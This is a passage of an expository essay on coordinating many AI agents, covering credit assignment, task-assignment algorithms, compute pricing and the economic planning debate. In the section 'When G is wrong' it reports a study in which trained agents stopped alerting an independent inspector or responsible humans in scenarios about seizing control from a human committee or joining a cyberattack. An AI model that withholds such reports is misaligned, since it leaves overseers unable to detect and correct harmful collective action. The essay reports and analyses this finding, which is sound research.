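Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, instead had a second model judge each worker's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report can't lose credit when the team fails, and a harmful one can't gain credit when the team succeeds. Neutral reports share the team's result. They compared this with two alternatives on BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard-to-find facts:

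| Training | Accuracy | Steps on the longest path |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.50% | 403 |
| Planner only, workers frozen | 70.39% | 422 |
| Everyone, shared credit | 71.00% | 323 |
| Everyone, credit judged by report | 73.49% | 244 |

Accuracy rose one point over the starting model, which could easily be chance on a benchmark of 1,266 questions. The shorter path is more convincing. Shared credit lowered accuracy slightly here, although it seemed to work for Zarov and colleagues, possibly because they compared 16 runs per question and Wu and colleagues compared four. But the models and tasks also differed. The judge sees the correct answer, so the method only works on practice questions that somebody has already solved.

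Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, run actual counterfactuals instead of relying on a judge's opinion of a report. Their method, C3, goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message, replaces it with a different message the agent might have written, and lets the rest of the team finish. If the team communicates only through recorded text, restoring the text is enough to go back, because the record up to that point is the complete state. In a physical environment, the world itself would have to be reset.

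On a two-agent chain, ranking the alternatives with four reruns per message gave a correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough reference, compared with 0.29 for a learned critic of the kind COMA uses. Reruns become unreliable when the record is missing something that affects the outcome, such as the contents of a website that has since changed.

Chen and colleagues tested workflows with two to ten decision points, whereas Google's operating system took 15,314 model calls. Testing four alternatives for each call, with four reruns each, would require about 245,000 partial reruns. If the average rerun cost half as much as the original $917 run, the total would exceed $110 million. A planner could instead test a small sample of the messages or use cheaper approximations, such as those in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which aims to discourage free-riding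 without many extra runs. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) has the agents bid for the right to act and uses the bids to assign credit, which is closer to setting prices.

Counterfactuals can also mislead. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) computed difference rewards by deleting one agent's findings before a final agent wrote the report. This did slightly worse than a shared reward. The final agent had never worked with a missing section, so the score partly measured how well it handled the omission. C3 avoids this problem by replacing a message with another plausible one. For language models, the default action matters more than it appears to in the server example, because a strange default changes how the other agents behave.

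Most of this work is very new. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) collected 84 works up to May and found that only one, an early version of C3, explicitly estimated the counterfactual value of individual messages. None of these experiments comes close to 1,000 agents.

### When G is wrong

A difference reward is only as accurate as the G it is computed from. Suppose the planner measured the shared server with one agent using it, found that it was worth 9, and assumed that every user would get 9. Under this G, each new user adds 6.5, so the rewards send all ten agents to the server and the true total is 0. Selfish agents would have reached 28.5, because they respond to how slow the server actually is. Aligning the agents more closely with this G makes the result worse, because they all act on the planner's mistake.

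The error can also be an omission. Zarov and colleagues tested their model at ten points in training on scenarios where the agents had a reason to alert a human. The agents almost never took part in anything harmful. But in a scenario where they could take control away from a human committee, their reports to an independent inspector became rare. At training step 50, at least one agent raised a concern with the inspector in every run. From step 100 onwards, this happened in at most 7% of runs. In a scenario about joining a cyberattack, the share of runs in which an agent alerted the responsible humans fell from 77% to zero. Reports about an unsafe product also fell, but mostly recovered later.

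Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents reported less because training never rewarded them for telling anyone outside the team, though they didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a planner that needs reports of problems has to include reporting in G and keep the agents from earning the reward with false alarms.

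## Deciding which agent gets which task

Once a planner has a list of tasks, it has to choose an agent for each one. In the simplest case there are n agents and n tasks, and each agent does exactly one task. If aᵢⱼ is the benefit of having agent i do task j, the *assignment problem* is to find the n pairs that make the total benefit, Σ aᵢⱼ, as large as possible. Suppose three agents would produce these benefits:

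| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A planner could take the best remaining agent-task pair each time. That gives task 1 to A (9), task 2 to B (4) and task 3 to C (2), for a total of 15. The best matching gives task 2 to A (8), task 1 to B (8) and task 3 to C (2), for a total of 18. A is the best agent for both task 1 and task 2, but B is almost as good at task 1 and much worse at task 2.

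The quick method, which computer scientists call greedy, always gets at least half of the best total. Each pair it picks can rule out at most two pairs of the best matching, and neither is worth more than the pair it picked. A planner could find the best matching here by checking all six, but with 20 agents there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ to check.

### Finding the best matching with prices

The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best matching without checking every possible one. It gives each task a price and subtracts that price from each agent's benefit to get a net benefit. When every price is zero, all three agents get their highest net benefit from task 1. The algorithm raises the price of task 1 until some agent would do equally well with another task, which happens at a price of 1. A now nets 8 from either task 1 or task 2, B nets 7 from task 1, and C nets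 2 from any task. If A takes task 2, B takes task 1 and C takes task 3, no agent could get a higher net benefit from a different task at these prices.

We can also use the prices to prove that this matching is the best. Whichever tasks the agents do, they can net at most 8 + 7 + 2 = 17 in total. Every full matching includes task 1, so adding back its price of 1 gives a total of at most 18.

In standard versions of the algorithm, the number of steps grows with n³. For 1,000 agents that is around a billion simple steps, which a computer can do in seconds.

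### Letting the agents bid

Bertsekas, in *Auction Algorithms*, describes another way to find the prices, first proposed in 1979. An agent without a task picks the one with the highest net benefit at current prices. It raises that task's price by the gap between its best and second-best net benefits, plus a small amount ε. It then takes the task, and any agent that held it before has to bid again. The auction ends when every agent has a task. With ε = 0.25, it takes four bids:

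| Bidder | Net benefit of tasks 1, 2 and 3 | New price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 1 | Task 1 rises to 1.25 | A gets task 1 |
| B | 6.75, 4, 1 | Task 1 rises to 4.25 | B takes task 1 from A |
| A | 4.75, 8, 1 | Task 2 rises to 3.50 | A gets task 2 |
| C | −1.25, −1.50, 2 | Task 3 rises to 3.50 | C gets task 3 |

Just after a bid, the bidder's net benefit is ε below the best it could get elsewhere. The gap can't grow while the agent holds the task, because the other prices never fall. Switching to any other full matching could therefore raise each agent's net benefit by at most ε, and the total by at most nε. Here nε is 0.75 and all the benefits are whole numbers, so a total within 0.75 of the best must equal the best.

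A larger ε ends the auction sooner but weakens the guarantee. With ε = 3.5, A's first bid raises the price of task 1 to 4.5, so B prefers task 2. The auction ends after three bids with a total of 15, the same as the greedy total.

With no ε, the auction may never end. *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (Bertsekas, 2023) gives an example with two tasks that three agents value equally and a third task that is worth nothing to them. The agents keep taking the two good tasks from each other without raising the prices. A small ε leads to a price war instead. If the good tasks are worth 100 and ε is 0.25, one agent settles for the worthless task after about 400 bids, although every matching has the same total value. This could easily happen with copies of one language model, because they would value most tasks almost equally.

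The usual remedy is to run the auction several times, starting with a large ε and reusing the final prices as ε shrinks. *Optimal transport* (2020) gives a worst-case time of O(N³ log(C/η)), where N is the number of agents, C is the largest benefit and η is the acceptable shortfall. When agents can do only some of the tasks, the limit on computation in *The equivalence between two classic algorithms for the assignment problem* (2018) depends on the number of possible agent-task pairs, so assigning 1,000 agents that can each do ten tasks takes far less computation than assigning 1,000 that can do any task. Bertsekas considers auctions faster than Hungarian-type methods for many problems, but acknowledges that assessments differ.

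For a large population, the auction's other advantage is that agents can work out their own bids. They can bid at different times and use slightly out-of-date prices, and nobody has to collect the whole table of benefits. (Using prices to divide a shared resource, such as compute, is a separate problem.)

The contract net is a looser procedure without prices. The main example in *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) is a simulated network of sensors that tracks vehicles across a large area. A manager program with computing power but no sensors announces the task, who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Each eligible sensor program sends the nearest manager a bid listing its position and sensors. The manager then awards contracts to a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. A contractor can divide its task and announce the parts, which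 makes it a manager too.

Because Smith's manager compares whole sets of bidders, it can notice that two excellent sensors cover the same road. A table with one number for each agent and task can't represent this overlap. But the procedure doesn't guarantee a good total. If a manager awards each task to the best free agent, announcing the three tasks in the order 1, 2, 3 gives a total of 15, while announcing task 2 first gives 18.

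### Teams, schedules and traffic

Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, classify allocation problems by whether a robot can do one task at a time or several, whether a task needs one robot or several, and whether the planner assigns tasks only for the present or also plans ahead. This gives eight classes, the simplest of which is the assignment problem.

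If an agent can do any five tasks and their benefits add up, the planner can list it as five agents and still use the same algorithm. The problem becomes hard when tasks use different amounts of an agent's capacity. It is also hard when tasks need teams, because 50 agents can form about 10¹⁵ different teams and each may have a different value. These problems are NP-hard, which means every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

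Planning ahead can be hard even with identical agents. Suppose two copies of a model have five tasks that take 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours. If the planner assigns the longest tasks first, each to the copy that is free soonest, the work takes seven hours. The best schedule gives both three-hour tasks to one copy and takes six. The mathematician Ronald Graham proved in 1969 that with two identical workers, the longest-first rule never takes more than one-sixth longer than the best schedule. A planner's time estimates will often be off by more than that, so finding the best schedule may not be worth the effort.

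Gerkey and Matarić also assume that tasks are independent. That excludes the database migration, where two of the tasks must wait for the design. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* extends their scheme to tasks that constrain one another or affect one another's value.

Warehouse robots slow one another down by causing traffic. By mid-2025, Amazon had deployed one million robots across more than 300 facilities, where they carry shelves and packages. A robot 20 seconds from a shelf is a better choice than one 30 seconds away, unless it would have to wait another 25 seconds in a crowded aisle. Crowding depends on which jobs the other robots receive, so the benefits in the table change as the planner assigns work.

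Amazon trained a group of models called DeepFleet on records of past robot movements to predict this traffic. The models predict where robots will go and what they will do, which Amazon can use to forecast congestion. Amazon knows exactly which algorithms its robots run, but according to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power.

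*DeepFleet* (2025), a technical report from Amazon Robotics, compares four model designs on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors not used in training. Each model predicted 60 seconds ahead. The best one overall predicts each robot's next action from the robot's recent history and its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. Its predicted positions were off by 8.68 metres on average, even after the evaluation allowed for differences in timing. It predicted overall congestion much better, with an error of 3.4% in the share of time robots lose to delays caused by other robots. If robots actually lose 20% of their time, that is an error of less than one percentage point. A model that treated the whole floor as an image had about nine times as many parameters and an error of 187%.

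Amazon says DeepFleet improves the fleet's travel efficiency by 10%, but doesn't explain in either of its announcements how it measured this. Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* reports that an earlier model raised throughput by 4.4% in simulation and reduced errors in travel-time estimates by 30% to 40%. Amazon says DeepFleet already helps assign tasks, but having it choose the assignments directly is a longer-term goal. For now, it probably helps with allocation mainly by better estimating how long each job will take.

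### When the agents are language models

Gerkey and Matarić assume each robot can estimate how well it would do a task and at what cost. The benefit is the expected quality minus the expected cost, so a robot with quality 20 and cost 10 is as good a choice as one with quality 15 and cost 5. They call an allocation optimal if no better one could be found with the information available, even if that information is wrong.

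This can be a serious weakness with language models. Suppose agent B in the first table reports a benefit of 10 for task 2, when the true figure is 4. The Hungarian algorithm then gives task 1 to A and task 2 to B, for a reported total of 21 and a true total of 15. The planner gets the greedy result despite using an exact method.

When agents bid their estimated chance of completing a task, choosing the highest bidder favors overestimates, especially if the agents are nearly identical. Suppose 100 copies each have a 60% chance of success, and their estimates vary randomly around that figure with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 85% on average, but it comes from the copy that most overestimated its chance, which is no more likely to succeed than the others.

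Past results are a safer guide, but a planner needs a lot of them. To distinguish an agent that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time, it needs results from about 350 comparable tasks for each. An agent that exists for an hour will never build up such a record, but thousands of copies of one model can do so together, so it is more practical to estimate the ability of each model than of each agent.

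The copies still differ in what they have read. In the database migration, the worker that designed the new database already understands it, so it may rewrite the shop's code fastest. But if its memory is nearly full, a fresh copy with a good summary could do better.

Filling in the table of benefits can also cost more than computing the best assignment from it. With 1,000 agents and 1,000 tasks, the table has a million benefits to estimate. If each estimate took one model call at six cents, the average in Google's operating system run, the table would cost $60,000 before any agent started work. Grouping the agents by model and the tasks by type would avoid most of this cost. Four models and 20 types of task would require only 80 estimates.

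Agents could instead settle the allocation in conversation, but the weakest model in the group then limits the result, according to *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's alternative, each robot arm chooses its own action and reports it to a central program in a fixed format, along with any limits on when others can use the same object or space. The program applies simple rules to stop conflicting actions. In simulations, this succeeded about as often as conversation with less than one-seventieth of the communication. The system prevents conflicts between actions and doesn't allocate tasks, but a fixed format could also help with bids, and Smith's announcements and bids already had one in 1980.

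### Strong planners and cheaper workers

A planner that chooses which model handles each task can reserve the most capable model for the work that needs it. In July 2026, Cursor tested this by asking its agent system to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the agents had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor graded the results on a suite of millions of database queries that the agents didn't know about.

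The test covered four combinations of models. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own cheaper model. The costs of the two middle runs come from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, which gives the figures from Cursor's charts.

| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
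| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

After four hours, the four databases answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly, and all later reached 100%. Lin concludes that only a few moments in a large task need a frontier model, such as the initial division of the work and the main design decisions. In the cheapest run, the planner used a small fraction of the tokens but accounted for about two-thirds of the cost.

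The workers cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the cheapest one. Differences in token use seem to explain part of this gap, though The Decoder attributes it almost entirely to the price of the models. By its figures, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the cheapest run 2.6 billion. Since workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, the GPT-5.5 workers must have used at least about four times as many as the Composer workers in the cheapest run. A worker model's price per token is therefore a poor guide to its total cost.

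The fairest comparison is between runs with the same planner. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 without a cheaper model, which cost $5,153 and $20,057. Using Composer for the workers cut these bills by 74% and 89%, although Cursor graded the more expensive runs only informally. Grok 4.5 in both roles cost less than Fable 5 with Composer, so splitting the roles between models wasn't the only way to save money. Fable 5 needed fewer planning tokens than Opus 4.8, but its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus 4.8's workers. Cursor reported only one run of each combination, so we can't tell whether Fable 5's plans left more for the workers to do or the run was unlucky.

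The test also provides little evidence about weak workers. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 came third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A strong model may still suit a role badly. Cursor had wanted to use the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model was very sensitive to the exact wording of its instructions and got into runaway spirals. Cursor had no time to rewrite the instructions, so it went back to GPT-5.5.

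The scores also depended on the system around the models. An older version of Cursor's system, with the same models and time limit, did worse with every combination, scoring between 11% and 77%. Its planners sometimes assigned the same work twice by accident. In the run with Grok 4.5, the agents produced 54 code packages, including three separate ones for SQL, the database query language. Altogether, 1,173 agents edited the same file, which caused 7,771 conflicts between their changes. The new version requires planners to make design decisions themselves and to check that no two branches of the tree are deciding the same question. With Grok 4.5, it produced nine packages, and its most contested file had 47 conflicts. But Cursor had also changed how the system stores code, resolves conflicts, splits oversized files and reviews work, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from dividing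 the work better. Lin suspects that the reviews played a major part in the quality of the runs.

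## What the planner must know, and what prices can do instead

A computer can match 1,000 agents to 1,000 tasks in seconds, but only after someone has supplied a million values, one for the benefit of each agent doing each task. Economists spent much of the twentieth century arguing about the same problem at the scale of a country. They disagreed about whether a central planner could ever have the information it needs to run an economy, or whether only a market can put that information to use.

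### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). In a socialist economy the state owns all the machines and raw materials, so nobody buys or sells them and they have no market prices. Even a planner that knew exactly which goods people want couldn't work out the cheapest way to make them. Mises's example is a new railway, which would make some transport cheaper but use up labour, iron and coal that other projects also need. Without prices, the planner has no common unit for comparing the costs with the savings.

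The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that the planner could set the prices itself. A planning board would announce a price for each resource, and the managers of state factories would choose the cheapest way to produce at those prices. The board would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus, until supply matched demand. By 1967, in *The Computer and the Market*, Lange thought even this procedure was old-fashioned, because he believed a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He still saw a role for markets in problems too large for any computer.

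Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the real difficulty is getting the data for the equations, which no single person or office has. An economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle this week or which ship has a half-empty hold. Statistics lose these details because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek therefore wanted decisions left to the "man on the spot", who can learn what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of users cut back, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

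Economists disagree about who won the socialist calculation debate. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, describe two histories of it. In the standard one, Lange showed that planners could imitate a market, and the Austrians lost. In the revised one, the two sides talked past each other, because Lange sought a balance under fixed tastes and technology while the Austrians cared about adjusting to constant change. Cottrell and Cockshott, who favour socialist planning, accept neither history. They consider Lange's model inadequate, but argue that computing power matters and that the computers of 1993 were already good enough to plan an economy using hours of labour as the common unit.

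### Computing, collecting and truthful reports

The debate runs together three obstacles: computing the plan, collecting the knowledge it depends on, and getting truthful reports.

Better technology helps a planner most with computing the plan. Yuri Maltsev, in a 1990 foreword to Mises's essay, recalls the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joking that, even with computers, a complete and consistent plan for a single year would take 30,000 years to draw up. That plan would have covered millions of products. A planner with 1,000 agents has a far smaller problem, and it can usually settle for a good plan when the best one is too hard to find.

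A faster computer doesn't help a planner that lacks the necessary information. A factory manager, for example, may prefer not to report an idle machine, because spare capacity makes the year's work easier. Jacek Kochanowicz recounts in an introduction to Mises's essay that Hayek raised this problem against Lange in 1940. Hayek argued that Lange's board would need a great many controllers to check the managers' calculations and compare them with what the managers could have done instead. Maltsev writes that Soviet planners set a firm's profit as a percentage of its costs, so a firm earned more by spending more. An AI planner would repeat this mistake if it based each worker's compute budget on how much compute the worker used last time.

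The missing common unit is less of a problem for AI planners because they buy compute and model calls at market prices. Mises observed that state-owned firms can keep sensible accounts as long as a market economy surrounds them. An AI planner lacks prices only for things that exist inside the project, such as a reviewer's time or a place in the queue for merging code, and it can create those prices itself.

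### Setting a price for compute

Suppose three agents share 100 GPU-hours, where a GPU is the kind of chip that runs AI models. The planner announces a price p per hour, and each agent i chooses the number of hours xᵢ that maximises

uᵢ(xᵢ) − p·xᵢ

Here uᵢ(xᵢ) is the value of xᵢ hours to agent i's work. Let uᵢ = wᵢ ln xᵢ, so that each extra hour is worth less than the one before, and let the three agents' weights wᵢ be 1, 3 and 6. Each agent buys hours until one more is worth exactly the price p, so wᵢ/xᵢ = p. It therefore asks for wᵢ/p hours, and the three together ask for 10/p. This total equals 100 when p = 0.1, and the agents get 10, 30 and 60 hours.

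One more hour is now worth 0.1 to every agent, so moving hours between them can't raise the total value. The planner only had to learn the total demand, not the weights.

The planner can find the price by Lange's method. At a starting price of 0.05, the agents ask for 200 hours. If the planner raises the price by 0.0004 for every hour of excess demand, the price goes to 0.090, 0.094 and 0.097, and demand falls to 111, 106 and 103 hours. Larger steps can make the method fail. With 0.0025 per hour, a price that starts at 0.11 goes to 0.087, 0.124 and 0.076, moving further from 0.1 each time. Lange admitted in 1967 that his original proposal had assumed the process would converge, and that real markets may not converge.

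Prices also reduce the incentive to lie. If the planner gave out hours in proportion to the weights that agents reported, every agent that cared only about its own work would exaggerate. If agents have to pay for hours, an agent that exaggerates ends up buying hours that are worth less to it than they cost. But with only three agents, the one with the largest weight can gain by asking for less than it wants, which lowers the price. If it acts as though its weight were 3.3 instead of 6, it gets 45 hours for 3.3 credits instead of 60 hours for 6. It gains about 1.0 overall, while the total value of everyone's work falls by about 0.4. With 400 agents of each type, its most profitable false weight is 5.99, so it gains almost nothing by lying.

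### When a quota works better

The planner could instead give each agent a fixed quota of work. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman compared the two methods for a planner that must decide before it knows what the work will cost. The expected advantage of a price over a quota is

Δ = s²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

The marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of work, and s² is the variance of the planner's error in estimating it. C″ is how fast the marginal cost rises as the agent does more work. B″ is how fast the marginal benefit changes, and it is negative when each unit is worth less than the one before.

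With a quota, the agent does the planned amount even if the work turns out to be unexpectedly hard. With a price, it does less when the work is hard and more when it is easy. That saves money, but the planner can no longer be sure how much work will get done.

Suppose the planner's estimate of the marginal cost is $2 too high or $2 too low, so s² = 4, and let C″ = 1. For a worker that reads customer reviews, one more review is worth about as much as the last, so let B″ = −0.2. Then Δ = 4 × 0.8 / 2 = 1.6, and the price is better by $1.60. Now suppose each unit of work puts load on a payment system that is close to failing, and the benefit of more work falls steeply, so let B″ = −3. Then Δ = 4 × (−2) / 2 = −4, and the quota is better by $4.

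Using copies of one model can make quotas better than prices. Suppose ten workers read reviews, and the benefit depends on the total number they read. If the planner misjudges each worker's cost independently, the errors partly cancel, and prices are better by $16 in total. If the workers are identical and all find the same material unexpectedly hard, they all cut back at once under prices, and quotas are better by $20.

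Weitzman's comparison assumes that the planner sets one price or one quota and does not revise it. A planner that can revise either one every few seconds will make smaller mistakes, unless the damage happens faster than the planner can react.

### What the theorems prove

Hayek admired prices because people need to know so little to use them. In the 1970s, Leonid Hurwicz and, separately, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter formalised this idea. They measured a procedure by how many numbers its messages must contain for the participants to confirm that an allocation is efficient. With n agents and L goods, the price system needs n(L − 1) numbers, and no other decentralised procedure that meets certain technical conditions can use fewer. For 1,000 agents, five resources and a currency, that is 5,000 numbers. If each agent instead reported the value of every combination of the five resources, at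 ten levels of each, the planner would receive 100 million numbers.

These results are about confirming that an allocation is efficient, which is easier than finding one, and they don't deal with lying. They also assume that agents don't affect each other directly and have no all-or-nothing needs. Suppose two agents each have a training run worth 10 credits that needs 80 of the 100 available GPU-hours and is useless with fewer. Both ask for 80 hours at any price below 0.125 credits per hour, and neither asks for any above it. A planner that knows about both runs can pick one. The theorems also have little bearing on a planner that already holds much of the information, for example because it can read its agents' files.

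A theorem from computer science seems to count against central planning. In 2002, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint plan for two or more agents is NEXP-complete when each agent sees only part of the situation. This means no method can solve every such problem exactly in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions at each of five steps, and each sees one of two signals between steps. A plan for one agent has to cover 31 situations, so each agent has 2³¹ possible plans, and there are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of plans. With ten steps, each plan has to cover 1,023 situations.

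But this result concerns the worst case and the exact optimum, and a planner may easily find a plan that is good enough. It also doesn't favour markets, since agents that trade would have to solve the same problem to reach the same outcome. The problem is hard largely because agents must act without knowing what the others have seen. If they could share every observation instantly and without using any resources, the problem would fall into a class that most computer scientists believe is easier, though still hard. Good communication may therefore matter more than whether the system is centralised or decentralised.

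### Agents that a planner can copy and read

Hayek's "man on the spot" kept much of his knowledge in his head, but an AI agent's knowledge is in its model and its stored text, and whoever runs the agent can copy both. If a worker notices that a supplier has spare capacity, it can record this in words in its log, so the planner doesn't have to rely on statistics. Unlike a Soviet ministry dealing with a factory manager, the planner can also copy the worker and ask the copy what it would do with twice the compute, without interrupting the original.

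This weakens Hayek's objection but doesn't remove it. A planner with 1,000 agents still has to rely on summaries, which leave out details much as statistics do. The logs contain only what the agents wrote down. For anything else, the planner has to question copies of the agents or leave the decision to the worker, as Hayek recommended.

The objection again applies almost fully when the agents belong to different parties. Suppose the bicycle company's planner negotiates with a wholesaler's agent. The wholesaler won't hand over the agent's log, because the log may show the lowest price the agent would accept. The planner also can't copy the agent, and has little way of checking what the agent reports.

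In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli argues that AI could not replace a market even with far more data and computing power. Some agents, like a speed camera, only respond to a trigger. Others, like a chess program, can work out how to reach a given goal. Only "proactive" agents set new goals, and Martinelli puts entrepreneurs in this group. An entrepreneur might start selling a remote control for washing machines before any household has asked for one. AI systems get their goals from developers, training data or users, so Martinelli thinks an economy planned by AI would continue optimising for old goals and couldn't keep up with change.

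The difficulty is deciding what counts as a new goal. Martinelli's entrepreneurs all seek profit of some kind, and their new goals, such as buying copper abroad, are ways of getting it. An AI agent told to increase a company's profit could arrive at the same goals while pursuing that profit. Cursor's root planner already invents tasks that nobody gave it. Martinelli considers more general AI only in a footnote, and there calls it reasonable to assume that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle. That is a large assumption, and a conclusion about all future AI that depends on it can't be much more certain than the assumption itself.

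A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. A planner that ranks every proposal by a fixed objective will pass over good ideas that serve a different objective. If a worker finds that the company should lease bicycles instead of selling them, a planner whose only objective is to finish a sales report has no reason to pursue the idea. Someone has to tell the planner to send such findings to the principal.

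Martinelli is also writing about whole economies, in which the planner would have to give each person the exact car they would have bought. The case for central planning is strongest when all the agents work for one principal. The planner can then ask what the principal wants, read the logs and test changes on copies, and the agents have less reason to mislead it. Albert and Hahnel note in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* that, under certain conditions, a planning board can get enough information for an efficient plan by trying out prices or quantities if it knows the social welfare function, a rule for weighing everyone's interests. A company comes much closer to having such a rule than a country does.

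Even the national plan that Cottrell and Cockshott propose lets consumer choice guide production. In Martinelli's account, workers spend labour certificates on the goods they like, and planners adjust production to match. AI could improve the forecasts, but no country has tested such a system properly. Chile began a computerised planning project called Cybersyn in 1972, but the 1973 coup ended it. Even if such a plan would work, whether anyone should have that much power is a separate question.

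### Markets and bargaining between agents

If agents have different owners, a market may be a better way to coordinate them, but somebody has to design it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. People can build one deliberately or it can emerge by accident, and it can be sealed off from the human economy or open to it. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect one to emerge by accident and be open unless somebody intervenes. They worry about a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that many researchers blame on automated trading. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, might slow the spread of a crisis.

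One proposal is to auction scarce compute and data, giving every user's agent the same starting budget. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The result should pass an "envy test", meaning that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

Equal budgets can reduce the total value produced. If the three agents in the GPU example had nothing else to spend their credits on, each would get 33.3 hours, and the total value would fall from 37.1 to 35.1. This is a waste if the agents are workers in one company, but it may be fair if they represent three different people, since nobody can show that a person with a weight of 6 has six times the need of a person with a weight of 1. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents could still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need some other way to take part.

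In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, proposes that AI agents bargain over problems that governments now handle with rules. The idea builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could make a deal that suited them both. In practice, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result costs too much. Krier thinks AI agents could greatly reduce these costs. For example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma could charge diesel trucks for entering the street, and a truck's agent would compare the charge with the cost of a detour. In an emergency, the charge would drop to zero.

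Making bargaining easier doesn't stop people from holding out for more money. Krier suggests that neighbours dealing with a property developer each privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and that software turn these into one offer with a common price. Krier argues that honesty is then the best strategy, but a household can sometimes gain by overstating its minimum. Suppose ten households have minimums of $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000, and all must agree. The common payment has to be at least $10,000, and the household with the highest minimum can push it up by claiming $11,000, at the risk of losing the deal. Krier would discourage this with a fee that rises with the price a person claims.

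In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a more general limit. If a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it isn't certain that a trade would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money. AI agents still face this limit, however fast they negotiate, if their owners' valuations stay private.

Krier accepts that bargaining can't settle everything. A political decision must first establish whether residents start with a right to clean air or truck operators start with a right to enter, and this affects who ends up richer. Courts still have to enforce the deals. Nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a pathogen, so Krier leaves catastrophic risks to the state.

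### The Ripple Effect Protocol

In Hayek's example, it doesn't matter why tin has become scarce. But a factory should react differently to a week-long shortage than to one that will last for years, and today's price alone may not distinguish them. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) has each agent send its neighbours both its decision and "sensitivities", which describe how that decision would change if conditions changed. A wholesaler might order 120 units, and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10% and five fewer if its supplier's capacity improved.

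Each agent combines the sensitivities it receives into a few coordination variables, such as a target level of stock, and uses these variables in its next decision. The sensitivities can be numbers, which a formula combines, or text, which a language model summarises. If the whole group has to agree, a final step takes the median of all the agents' variables.

Chopra and colleagues compared this with agents that exchanged their decisions and reasoning in ordinary messages. One test was the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain in which small changes in customer demand tend to cause increasingly large swings in orders further up the chain. In another, 20 agents had to agree on a time and price for seeing a film.

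| Measure | Ordinary messages | With sensitivities |
|---|---|---|
| Beer Game: total cost | $7,300 | $4,251 |
| Beer Game: rounds to settle after demand doubled | 10 or more | 3 to 4 |
| Film: share of agents who agreed | 35% at most | 70% to 75% |

Text worked slightly better than numbers in the Beer Game, where numerical sensitivities led to a cost of $4,680. In a third test, where 12 fishing companies shared the same waters, sensitivities kept the fishery above a critical threshold for two seasons longer but only delayed the collapse of the fish population. Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Social Orchestration for Agentic Systems*, argue that no market mechanism can resolve some conflicts between private and common interests. That claim is too strong where a planner can measure the harm and charge for it, as a difference reward does on a shared server, but the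 fishing companies had no such planner.

The agents all ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, with three to five trials of each set-up. A stronger model might make better use of ordinary messages. The protocol also assumes that agents cooperate, and an agent that lied about its sensitivities could mislead its neighbours. This makes the protocol hard to use between agents with competing owners, where the case for decentralisation is strongest.

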